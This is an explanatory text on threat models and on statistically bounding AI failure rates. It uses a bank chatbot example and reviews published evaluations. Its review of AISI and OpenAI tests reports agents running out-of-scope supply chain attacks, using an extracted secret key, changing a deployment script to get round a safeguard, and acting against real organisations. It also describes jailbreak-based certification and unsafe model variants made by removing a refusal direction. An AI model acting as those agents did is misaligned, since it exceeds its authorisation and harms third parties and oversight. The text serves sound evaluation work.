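Researchers who study image classifiers usually state their threat model as a perturbation set. The guide *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification* defines this as a set Δ(x) of altered versions of an image x. A network is robust if it gives every image in Δ(x) the same class as x. The image proofs in the previous section used the most common version, in which every number in the image can change by up to ε. Other versions limit the Euclidean distance from the original, or let an attacker change a few pixels by any amount.

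A proof for one of these sets may not cover another. Changing every number in a 3,072-number image by one step of brightness moves it a Euclidean distance of about 55 steps, the square root of 3,072. A Euclidean limit that allows this also allows changing a single number by 55 steps, which a proof about one-step changes doesn't cover. A slight rotation can change many pixels by large amounts, which puts the rotated image outside both sets. The guide warns that a proof about small pixel changes gives false security if the real threat is rotation, and that "verified robust" is meaningless without a threat model.

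Because such a proof covers every image in the set, it holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how many attempts they make. It applies equally to someone who can use the weights to calculate the most damaging changes and to someone who can only submit images and see the answers. What the proof shows still depends on how failure is defined. Under the guide's definition, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is robust if it makes the same mistake for every permitted change.

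Engineers use an operational design domain for self-driving vehicles, which describes the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give road layout, speed limits and weather as examples. They call safety in a particular context of use "downstream" and contrast it with "upstream" work on general-purpose models, which covers concerns beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, arguing that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks without such a description.

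The bank's domain might be typed English messages of up to 2,000 characters from logged-in customers. Ordinary code can enforce the length limit and the login but not the customer's honesty, so a claim that depends on honesty rests on an assumption that customers may break. A domain also lists conditions without their frequencies, so it can define the scope of a universal claim but is not enough to determine a failure rate. A car that fails only in heavy rain will fail more often in Manchester than in Madrid, even if its domain includes both cities.

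Khlaaf considers threat modelling, a security method, less suitable for exploring the harms that a model could cause, because security protects a system from hostile surroundings while safety protects the surroundings from the system. This criticism is fair when a threat model lists only attackers, but weaker when it also includes ordinary users, chance, the system's own actions, and harms to people who never use the system.

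### Can a model be safe in itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless without a specified context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that leads the victim to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the page or attachment. The model could therefore reliably refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

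In such cases, the same output from the same state is a failure in one setting and acceptable in another, so a grader can't tell which it is from the state and output alone. The definition of failure has to include facts about the setting, and those facts belong in the threat model.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse and consider it weaker for accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot verify consent. The bank has a milder version of this problem. A grader can see a balance in a message, but whether the customer is entitled to see it may depend on a power of attorney that isn't in the assistant's records.

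Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to build safety measures into the model itself. But this concerns where to put defences. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that work on the model has some use, and their claim that safety questions need a context could still be true. A better counterexample would be a model too weak to do a certain kind of harm in any context. The claim that it can't do that harm would hold for every source of inputs, so nobody would need to choose one, but it would be as hard to establish as any universal claim.

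David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument from engineering. A metal rod is rated for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and tests show whether it meets that rating. The same rod can pass for one application and fail for another. According to Manheim, language models have no comparable specification. People who call a model safe often haven't said what would count as unsafe, and without that their claim has no content.

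Critics reply that a rod is equally strong with or without a written standard, and that people can discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without an official one. Manheim accepts that the facts don't depend on a standard, but says his argument is about what people claim and how confident they can be. He also accepts informal standards, so anyone who can describe what the bear might do already has one. A more serious objection is that people know what cars are for, but nobody knows in advance everything people will do with a language model. Any standard will omit some uses, and developers may learn to satisfy it without making the model safer. This is a good reason to keep revising a standard, but it doesn't make claims without one meaningful.

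### Reading a published failure rate

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published failure rates for OpenAI models working as agents on simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 did so in none. A supply chain attack reaches its targets by tampering with software they rely on.

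The 29.2% figure applies to AISI's test conditions and is not the chance that Astra will attack someone in everyday use. AISI simulated difficult challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools, and the agents could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. There was no attacker, so the inputs came from AISI's instructions and the simulated results of the model's own actions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, but a supervisor who answered "no" would have put it in a different state.

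Under these conditions, Astra attacked more often than Sol. The results do not give a rate for real use, for Astra with its classifiers on, or for other kinds of misconduct. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

The wording of the instructions alone can change the rate. In AISI's evaluation of supply chain attacks, also reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Differences in the tasks, the instructions or the definition of a completed attack could account for the gap between 12% and 29.2%, and none of these figures is the model's general rate of misconduct.

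The definition of failure matters just as much. AISI also measures cheating, which includes any out-of-scope or prohibited action that a model takes to achieve its goal. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported. Two of OpenAI's own tests even reverse the order of the two models:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
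|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks | Completed supply chain attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's very hard cybersecurity tasks, with a forbidden target planted nearby | Substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks | Action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The system card describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI's two tests support this and AISI's test counts against it, so the comparison has a clear answer only for a stated set of tasks and failures.

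Sometimes even the testers' own boundary is unclear. AISI ran one challenge in July 2026 with live internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, AISI had meant to authorise attacks only on simulated networks. The instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. All 10 runs fail if the rule is to stay within what AISI intended, but fewer might fail if the rule is only to obey explicit instructions.

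### Threats that nobody listed

A threat model can include only the failures its writers thought of, and the most damaging one may not be among them. AISI based its supply chain test on earlier incidents, and says that how to find failures no previous model has shown is an open technical question.

The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI may be fixing known failures one at a time. Its evidence is that the rate of attacks on the planted target fell from 55.4% to zero, while harmful outcomes in realistic office tasks fell only by a factor of two to three. That factor is right for the default setup, in which the model is instructed when to ask for approval (8.0% to 3.0%), but without those instructions the rate fell by a factor of more than five (18.8% to 3.4%). OpenAI also states that it built no training tasks specifically to target the planted-target test.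 The difference between the tests may also arise because a test of one specific action can reach zero more easily than a test that counts many kinds of harm. Still, a zero on a test for a known threat is weak evidence about unknown ones, and OpenAI warns against generalising from it.

Test inputs drawn from a broad record of actual use can include threats that nobody listed. For the simulation in the table, OpenAI took real past tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the model write a new one. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it changed a deployment script to get round a safeguard.

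This method also has gaps. The grader sorted misconduct into 11 categories, so it may have missed misconduct that fitted none of them. Several models had produced the earlier turns, so the test leaves out states that only Astra's own earlier actions would create. A company's staff are also unlikely to attack its systems, and OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

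In an open-ended audit, people or models look for unknown threats by exploring the system rather than running a fixed test, and report anything that seems wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Auditors can then add each discovery to a threat model and measure how often it occurs. An audit that finds nothing doesn't establish an upper bound on the failure rate, because the auditors' attempts follow no known distribution. A long search by skilled people with full access is still better evidence than a short one.

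Evaluators can also state what they have left out. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's list of conditions, which included disabled model safeguards, no security staff to respond and no cloud services. AISI also disclosed that an error in a router's settings had given the models easier access to the internal network than intended. The test therefore used a different threat model from the planned one, and readers can allow for this only because AISI published the error.

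If the bank states exactly what its claim covers, everything else is outside the claim, including threats that nobody has imagined and that no list of exclusions could name. Suppose the bank claims at most one disclosure per 10,000 typed English messages from logged-in customers, and a fraudster later extracts a balance by uploading an audio file. The claim may still be true, but the bank was wrong to rely on it when launching a service that also accepts audio.

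## How much does random testing establish?

To support its claim of at most one disclosure per 10,000 typed English messages, the bank could draw n messages at random from the reference distribution (the distribution that the claim is about) and send each one to the assistant. Suppose a perfect grader finds no failures. If the true failure probability is p, each test has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so n independent tests have a (1 − p)^n chance of all being clean. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

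(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank needs about 30,000 clean tests, since 3/30,000 is one in 10,000. The number of possible messages doesn't appear in the calculation, so 30,000 tests are enough even though there are about 10^470 messages of 100 tokens. The bound is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%, so even 99.9% confidence takes only about 2.3 times as many tests.

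### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the exact upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. Most of the published results below use the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

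| Failures in 10,000 tests | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 | Two-sided 95% interval, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 40 | 52.0 | 28.6 to 54.4 |

Four failures in 10,000 tests support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 messages. Five would be too many, because the upper bound on the failure rate would be 10.5 per 10,000, just above the claimed 10. With forty failures, even the lower bound is nearly three times the claimed rate.

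An assistant that meets the bank's claim can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in 30,000, a third of the rate the bank claims, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The bank can plan a longer test that allows a few failures, but it has to choose the length before it sees the results.

Measuring a rate precisely takes far more tests than showing that it is low. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of checking, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of a small network's outputs stay within a limit. The first method estimates the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.001 and needs 3,800,452 samples, while the second uses only the most extreme output in the sample and needs 12,510. Halving the permitted error in the first method quadruples the number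 of samples it needs.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes how often the method works. Whatever the true failure rate, if many testers each drew their own sample and calculated a bound, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true rate. This doesn't mean that a particular assistant with a clean record has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below its bound, because that also depends on how common bad assistants are.

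Suppose the bank tests 1,000 versions of its assistant on 10,000 messages each. Ten versions never fail, and the other 990 fail on average four times per 10,000 messages. Each faulty version has a 1.8% chance of a clean test, so about 18 of them pass, which makes 28 with the ten good ones. A clean test gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 10,000 messages, but nearly two thirds of these 28 versions fail more often than that. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because about 98% of the 1,000 bounds are correct.

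Retesting causes a similar problem. A version that fails three times per 10,000 messages has a 5% chance of passing one such test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the bank fixes each failure and then reruns the same messages, the last run is no longer a random test, because the developers have seen those messages. The repaired version needs a fresh sample, and anyone publishing a bound should also report the number of earlier attempts.

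The 95% confidence level accounts only for the chance involved in sampling the inputs. It doesn't account for a reference distribution that differs from real use or for mistakes by the grader.

### From a bound to a number of failures

A network that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. For a service with 10 million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 expected failures a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million requires about 3 million tests without a failure, and would still allow ten expected failures a day.

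Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula for the chance of at least one failure in N uses, assuming that p is constant and failures are independent:

Pr[at least one failure] = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

For p = 10^−6, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The bank expects a million messages a month, so an assistant with a one-in-a-million failure rate would probably disclose a balance in its first month.

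If the bank wants a 95% chance of no disclosures in a month, p can be at most about 5 × 10^−8. Showing with 95% confidence that p is this low takes about 58 million tests without a disclosure, or 58 for every message the claim covers. In general, testing can support a claim of zero failures only for far fewer inputs than were tested.

### Correcting for the grader

As before, a grader that misses a share m of failures and wrongly flags a share a of acceptable outputs reports an average rate of q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a. Solving for p gives:

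p = (q − a) / (1 − m − a)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs, and flags 0.15% of all outputs. The estimated true failure rate is (0.0015 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.063%. In a test of 10,000 messages, the grader would flag 15 outputs, about ten of them false alarms and five real failures. Dividing five by 0.8, to allow for the failures the grader missed, gives an estimate of about six failures in total.

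This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for 15 flags in 10,000 runs from about 8 to 25, so after correction the true rate could be anything from zero to 0.18%. The false-alarm rate is also an estimate, and if it were really 0.15%, all 15 flags could be false alarms. When flags are rare, the bank can avoid most of this uncertainty by having people check each one. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader missed. If no failures turn up in 10,000 tests and the grader catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 to 3.75 per 10,000.

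The correction also assumes that the grader catches 80% of the failures that actually occur. The bank would normally measure that rate on a set of known disclosures. If these all contain balances written in digits, the grader could catch 80% of them and still miss every balance written in words. The test result would then be the same whether the assistant never writes a balance in words or does so in 1% of its messages, so the bound doesn't cover that kind of disclosure. More tests with the same grader wouldn't reveal these failures. The bank would need another way to find new kinds of failure, such as having people read a random sample of the messages that the grader passed.

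### Tests that are not independent

The chance of at least one failure in k draws is at most k·p, even when the draws are dependent. The rule of three requires independent tests, because it multiplies together the chances that each test is clean. If one clean result makes the next more likely to be clean, the second adds less evidence than it would if the tests were independent.

Suppose the bank's 10,000 test messages come from 1,000 conversations of ten messages each. If the assistant has looked up the wrong record early in a conversation, several later messages may fail for the same reason. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent tests is:

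effective n = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

where c is the number of messages in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same conversation. With ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 messages are worth only about 1,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 to about 16 per 10,000. Unfortunately, a clean test provides no way to estimate ρ, since there are no failures to compare. The safest course is to count each conversation as one test. The bank can then claim that at most 3 in 1,000 conversations contain a disclosure.

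Taking many messages from the same customers has the same effect. If 200 customers supply all the messages, the test may include nobody with a joint account or a power of attorney, however many messages each customer sends. The bank should sample customers first and then treat each customer as one unit.

Some near-duplicate prompts are legitimate. If 90% of real customers ask for their current balance, an independent sample will consist mostly of that question, and the rule of three still holds. But if a tester writes 100 prompts and asks a language model for 100 paraphrases of each, the 10,000 messages may amount to little more than 100 independent tests, with a bound nearer to 3% than to 0.03%. Even this weaker bound requires the original 100 prompts to be a random sample from the reference distribution.

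### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers met these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered flight software that must have at most a 10^−9 probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the software fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

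They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement that developers see as they remove bugs. This reduces the testing needed, but by far too little to make it practical. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

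Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish this independence by experiment at very low failure rates. The same objection applies to a bank that multiplies its assistant's failure rate by its output filter's miss rate, because a disclosure in unusual wording could get past both.

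*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing around 96 deaths.

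A chat assistant is easier to test in one important respect, because a bank can run thousands of conversations in parallel. A car has to drive its miles, and flight software receives ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. They excluded such slow systems from their conclusion, which was about real-time control.

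Running three million tests of a chat assistant is therefore feasible, but grading them may not be. A person who took one minute to read each reply would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. The bank would have to use an automated grader and correct for its errors. The bank would also have to repeat the testing and grading after any update that could change p.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. The arithmetic supports this limited position, since testing can easily establish a bound of one in 10,000 but not a bound of one in a billion.

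### Using what the tester already knows

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for p that expresses the tester's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, the bound after n clean tests is still about 3/n. Under this prior, the chance that the next n uses will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

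A more favourable prior can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the bank has verified its lookup tool and is 90% sure that the assistant can never disclose a balance (p = 0). The bank wants to be 95% sure that p is at most one in a million. The number of clean tests it needs depends on how it spreads the other 10% of its belief over values of p above zero.

| If a disclosure is possible, p is… | Clean tests needed |
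|---|---|
| equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| one in 100,000 | about 75,000 |
| just above one in a million | about 750,000 |

All three figures are well below 3 million. Two tests are enough in the first row because the prior assumes that nearly every faulty assistant fails often, which is hard to believe after the bank's developers have removed the obvious faults. The last row is the cautious choice. But the calculation assumes the 90%, and tests without failures can't show whether that figure was reasonable. If the bank were 90% sure only that p was at most one in a million, testing might not help at all, because an assistant exactly at that limit would produce almost the same results as one just above it.

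Earlier tests are another source of prior evidence. If last month's version passed 2 million tests, the bank might need only a million more for this month's, provided the update didn't make disclosures more likely. Since training can change a network's behaviour in ways nobody intended, the bank would need evidence for that assumption too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how strong a claim could be supported by testing, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these seems to support stronger claims than any one of them alone, but not strong enough for the most demanding systems. Requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the work, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.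 For a target of one failure in a million messages, prior evidence could make an otherwise infeasible test feasible.

### Certificates for language models

Researchers have recently applied binomial intervals to language models and called this certification. These certificates are statistical, unlike the proofs from verification tools. They bound, with 95% confidence, the probability of failure under a distribution the researchers built.

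Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, tested whether models respond differently when a prompt mentions a different gender or race. One sample consists of a set of prompts that are identical apart from the group they mention, all with the same randomly chosen prefix. The researchers built three distributions of prefixes:

- random sequences of tokens
- a known jailbreak (a text designed to get round a model's safety training), mixed with random instructions from other jailbreaks and with a few tokens altered
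- the same jailbreak with random noise added to its numerical representation, which requires access to the model's internals

For each of 250 sets of prompts about professions, one study drew 50 random prefixes and calculated an interval for the probability of an unbiased response. Mistral 7B's average interval was 92% to 100% when the prefixes were random tokens, and 22% to 42% when they were mixed jailbreaks. GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time with the original jailbreak unchanged, but its average interval for the mixtures was 80% to 96%, a weakness that testing only the original would have missed.

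The random-token distribution includes every possible jailbreak of the chosen length. But the chance of drawing any particular one is negligible, as with the secret string of 12 letters, so a good result under this distribution is weak evidence about attackers. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their certificates as covering average behaviour, not the worst case. Their intervals for the profession prompts apply to the verdicts of an automatic bias detector, which agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases.

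Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the method to conversations. For each harmful target, such as instructions for making a weapon, they assembled 100 less obviously harmful questions and linked those with moderately similar meanings. Following these links at random produces a five-question conversation. In an adaptive version, the next question is more likely to move towards the target if the model answered the last one, and away from it if the model refused. Each conversation counts as one sample, which avoids treating related turns as independent tests. A conversation fails if GPT-4o grades any reply as revealing the target information.

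The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each target and distribution. These are the median intervals for the probability of failure across 40 cybercrime targets:

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

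Adapting to refusals made Claude Sonnet 4 fail more often and DeepSeek-R1 less often. The adaptive distribution represents only an attacker who reacts to replies by following this rule. A person who thought about each reply might do much better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an interval of 40% to 60% means that at least 40% of the possible question sequences, which can number up to 10 billion, lead to a failure. That follows only if every sequence is equally likely. If some sequences are more likely than others, a small share of them could account for 40% of the probability.

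The high lower limits are the most informative results. Fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 failed most of the time under the first distribution, but far too few to show that a model is safe. Nova Premier had no failures in 50 conversations, and its upper limit was still 7.1%. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals seemed to settle around there, but more samples would keep narrowing them. After 5,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit would be 0.07%.

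Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) identify certification's lack of resolution as a weakness when failures are rare, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If each random test fails with probability p, N tests contain N·p failures on average. When p is one in a million, 50 tests will almost certainly contain no failures, and a million tests will contain an average of one. Estimating such a rate with fewer tests requires methods that steer the sampling towards failures and then correct for that bias.

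## How are failures too rare for random testing measured?

The precision of a random test depends on how many failures turn up. In n independent tests, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate p, is:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

If p is one in a million, reducing this error to 30% takes about 11 million tests. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are statistical methods that steer the sampling towards failures, so they can need far fewer tests.

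### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a second distribution, Q, under which failures are common. Each input gets a weight, which is its probability under the reference distribution D divided by its probability under Q:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. If Q produces an input ten times as often as D does, a failure on that input counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as Q can produce every failure that D can.

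The bank could apply this to the earlier three-query example, where the true failure rate was 0.000308. It would send 10,000 messages but change the mix so that the riskier queries make up more than half of the test.

| Query | Share under D | Share in the test | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own current balance | 0.900 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Husband's savings | 0.099 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
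| List of customers | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 200 | 2.00 |

The weighted failures add up to 3.08, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.000308. The relative error of one such test is about 21%. A test of 10,000 messages in their ordinary proportions would have a relative error of 57%, and the bank would need about 74,000 such messages to match the weighted test.

If every input either always fails or never fails, the ideal Q contains only failing inputs, in the same proportions as under D. Each weight is then p, so a single test gives the right answer. But to construct this Q, the bank would have to know every failing input and their total probability p, which is what it wants to measure. In practice, testers have to guess a good Q, and a bad guess can be worse than ordinary random testing.

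Suppose the bank makes 99% of the test inputs list requests, 0.9% questions about the husband's account and 0.1% questions about customers' own balances. The weights are now about 0.001, 11 and 900. In roughly nine tests out of ten, every failure comes from a list request. The estimate is then about 0.0002, which is a third too low, yet the error calculated from the spread of the results is only 2%. In most of the other tests, one failure on the husband's account adds 11/10,000 to the estimate and makes it about four times too high. Once in 10,000 tests, a failure on a customer's own balance adds 900/10,000 and makes the estimate nearly 300 times too high. The estimate is still exactly right on average over all possible tests, but the bank will run only one test, so its own estimate can be badly wrong.

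In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe the same danger when failing inputs form two separate regions. If Q is centred on one region, an occasional sample from the other can have an enormous weight in the estimate. For relu networks with normally distributed inputs, they use an optimisation program to find the most likely failing input in each region, then sample around all of them. They prove that this keeps the relative error under control as failures become rarer. The program has to work through the network's weights much as a verifier does, so the method is unlikely to work for a large language model.

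### Rare answers to one question

To weight individual inputs, a tester needs to know their probabilities. The bank knows roughly what share of messages are list requests, but it has no formula for the probability of one exact message. A tester can get the probability of an answer much more easily, from the model's token probabilities. Several recent experiments therefore keep the question fixed and measure how often the model's random choice of answer leads to a failure.

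In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The reference distribution is the model's own distribution of answers at temperature one. For Q, they use a deliberately unsafe variant of the same model. To make it, they compute the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, called a "refusal direction", and partly remove it from the activations while the model writes. The variant refuses less often but otherwise writes much like the original.

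An answer's weight can become very large because it is a product over all the answer's tokens. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability just 10% higher than the variant does, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. They mix some of the original model's probabilities into each choice of token, which caps the factor that any one token can contribute. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes every later factor exactly 1. Using the variant only for those first tokens may be enough, since a leak often depended on one improbable first token in the experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues.

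Researchers tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had.

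For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers from the unsafe variant gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct ones. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^−4. Direct sampling with 10,000 answers can't confirm estimates much below that level, and the comparison left out requests where direct sampling found no failures. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to the model Phi-4. Harmful answers to that request may really be that rare, or the estimate may be too low because the unsafe variant seldom produces the kind of harmful answer the original model would give.

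These estimates apply only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability was 1.3 × 10^−7 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. A bank that measured one wording of a question very precisely would still know little about how the model responds when a customer words it differently. To make the measurement, the bank would also need access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

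Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger reduction in rollouts (sampled answers) in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They also measure randomness in the answers to fixed harmful prompts, with Qwen 3 4B at temperature one as the original model. They blend the scores that this model and an unsafe variant give each possible next token, instead of weighting answers from the unsafe variant. The blend ranges from the unsafe variant at α = 0 to the original model at α = 1. They measure how often the blend complies with the prompts at values of α where compliance is common, then extend the trend to α = 1. The logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly a straight line in α, so if the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the estimate for the original model would be 0.1%.

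The figure of 30 comes from a test of ranking prompts, not of measuring a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with which the model had never complied in 100 answers, and tested whether their method could separate those that got it to comply at least once in 100,000 answers from those that never did. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. It depends only on the ranking, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would get the same score. Their importance-sampling baseline also used the unsafe variant without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues rely on to control the weights. The straight line is an empirical pattern, as the post acknowledges, and it may not continue to α = 1 for another model or kind of failure.

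*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies, without using an unsafe variant, how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. The prompt is always the same opening about a rhinoceros in a forest, so the randomness is again in the answers. The reference distribution is the model's own 100-token continuations at temperature one. The paper measures difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

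Dorman and colleagues' method multiplies the probability of each continuation by e^(bφ), where φ is its difficulty score and b sets how strongly the score affects the probability. With b = 1, if one continuation scores ten points higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases about 22,000 times. To sample from the new distribution, the program cuts an existing continuation at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a fixed rule. They combined samples from several values of b and reweighted them to match the original distribution.

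Dorman and colleagues used about 400 million tokens each for this method and for direct sampling. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations but few or none in the most extreme ranges, while the tilted samples gave estimates for ranges that were orders of magnitude rarer. When the researchers doubled the length of their runs, some of these estimates changed by almost their full value, so they describe the estimates as probably right to an order of magnitude. The samples also revealed a weakness in the score, which counts a long nonsense word as advanced vocabulary, so many of the "hardest" texts repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. A search for extreme scores can therefore find texts that score highly without showing the failure the tester wanted to measure.

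### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a severity score for how close an acceptable output came to failure. For the bank, a grader could give 0 to a polite refusal, 40 to a reply confirming that someone has an account, 80 to a strong hint about the balance and 100 to a disclosure. Suppose the assistant runs at temperature zero, so that only the choice of message is random.

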